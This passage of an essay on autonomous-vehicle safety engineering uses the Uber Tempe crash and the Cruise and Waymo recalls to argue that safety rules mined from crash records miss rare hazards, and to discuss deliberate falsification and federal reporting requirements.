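Uber's worry about needless braking was legitimate. In December 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into Cruise cars that braked hard when another road user approached quickly from behind. It had received three reports of rear-end collisions, and Cruise later issued a recall for unexpected braking. A property that only requires more braking would push a system towards this error, so it needs a second property that limits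 hard braking when nothing is in the way. When its software was unsure, Uber chose not to have the car brake and relied on a person to catch the mistakes.

### Would mining have exposed the gap?

Probably not, if the miner had only ordinary operating records. This is reasoning from the published figures, not a finding of either investigation.

Most collisions in city traffic are minor. After a scraped door, pulling over is the right response, and the recording ends safely. Suppose a company has records of 500 collisions, and nobody was under the car in any of them. The rule "after a collision, pull over" would fit all 500, and each further minor collision would appear to confirm it. The miner would have no unsafe run from which to learn that the car should not pull over when someone is under it.

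In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise calculated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this fault once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles before the accident. If such collisions occur at random at those rates, the chance that five million miles of data would contain none is between 61% and 95%. By the rule of three, Cruise would have needed 30 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 10 million miles.

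Uber's records might even have supported the wrong rule. Its test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and the Tempe accident. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind. The test car did not hit a pedestrian in any of the 37. The NTSB does not say how often the test car had braked sharply before a rear-end crash. If it often had, a miner that labeled collisions as dangerous would have inferred a rule against sharp braking. Weighting crashes by severity, the obvious correction, has no effect when the records contain no severe crash.

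Attentive operators make the records look even safer. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing away from a crosswalk. If an operator braked for one of them, the run ended without harm. Uber could recover some of these cases because operators could mark a takeover as critical on a tablet. A miner that treated runs with critical takeovers as unsafe would have had a much better chance of finding the gap than one that counted only crashes.

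### The case for looking deliberately

Safety engineers could reply that these gaps were easy to find for anyone who looked. This is hard to dispute in Uber's case. The company trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, so someone there had already identified the hazard, but the software did not adequately account for it. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

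Analysts could have found the hazard behind the Cruise accident by going through the collision detector's outputs and asking what happens if each one is wrong. They would not have had to imagine the second car, the person lying low on the road or the unlucky view from the sensors that make this accident look more obscure. They would soon have listed the error "the software reports a frontal impact as a side impact", and could then have asked what the car would do to the person it had hit. Analysts can still fail to ask that question, since a set of properties is complete only relative to the hazards someone has listed.

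Simulation could have helped too. After the accident, Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing driving data and running simulations to find out when the fault could recur, but by then its engineers knew what to look for. A falsifier that defines failure as "the car is still in moving traffic after a side collision" would count a run in which the car drags someone to the edge of the road as a success. It would have a reasonable chance of finding the problem if failure were defined as "the car moves while a person is under it". Deliberate search could therefore probably have exposed both gaps, but only after someone had named the harm missing from the mined data.

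### School buses and other priorities

In a more recent recall, the rule at fault was that Waymo's driverless taxis should avoid impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that some taxis stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, detected that they might be in its way, and drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

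The rule amounted to "always, if the car is impeding a priority vehicle, it moves on". Preventing the harm requires a different property, "always, while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, a car that has stopped for it stays stopped". Waymo's remedy gives staying stopped priority over getting out of the way.

The rule had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour, until a release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the taxis predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the condition "impeding a priority vehicle" became true in encounters where it had previously been false. Reviewing the rule's wording again after the release would have revealed nothing new. A change to a learned or otherwise complex predictor is therefore a reason to retest every property that depends on its output.

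Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles and reported 12 traffic citations but no collisions. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 incidents, five of them after a November 5 letter in which Waymo gave assurances about software updates. The update did not reach the last vehicles until November 17, which may explain some of the five. An incident on January 12, 2026, which the NTSB has been investigating, happened after all the vehicles had the update, though it may have had another cause.

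Wrong priorities may also have contributed to the errors described in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On May 18, 2026, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed this to the taxis wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. This wording leaves open how much of the fault lay in the rule.

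Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a taxi on a 40 mph road that detected water it might not be able to cross, but only slowed down. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This protects people while engineers work on a better response, as long as Waymo can predict where the floods will be.

### What companies have to report

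When Uber was testing in Arizona in 2018, the state set no specific safety requirements for automated test cars with a person inside, and the federal safety self-assessment was voluntary. Companies now have to report safety defects to the federal regulator under Part 573 of the federal regulations. The filings by Cruise and Waymo describe the defect, the risk, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. A defect can require a filing even if it has not caused a crash, as in the school-bus recall.

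NHTSA also learns of individual crashes through its Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. After two such reports, NHTSA began investigating how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians. The investigation into hard braking also started from reports under this order. After the San Francisco accident, Cruise submitted one-day, ten-day and thirty-day reports.

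An accident report can show that a rule guarded against the wrong thing only if it continues past the first impact. A record of the San Francisco accident that ended when the taxi hit the woman would show a collision that another driver caused and the taxi could hardly have avoided. The fault in the rule appears in the next seven seconds, during which the taxi dragged her. In its first meetings with regulators, Cruise played or tried to play a video that included the dragging but did not mention it, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then suspended Cruise's driverless permit, partly because, it said, the company had not disclosed the dragging.

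Crash reports would have missed the school-bus problem because there were no crashes. NHTSA opened that investigation after a media report, according to Transport Topics, and Waymo found the first known case through its own fleet monitoring.
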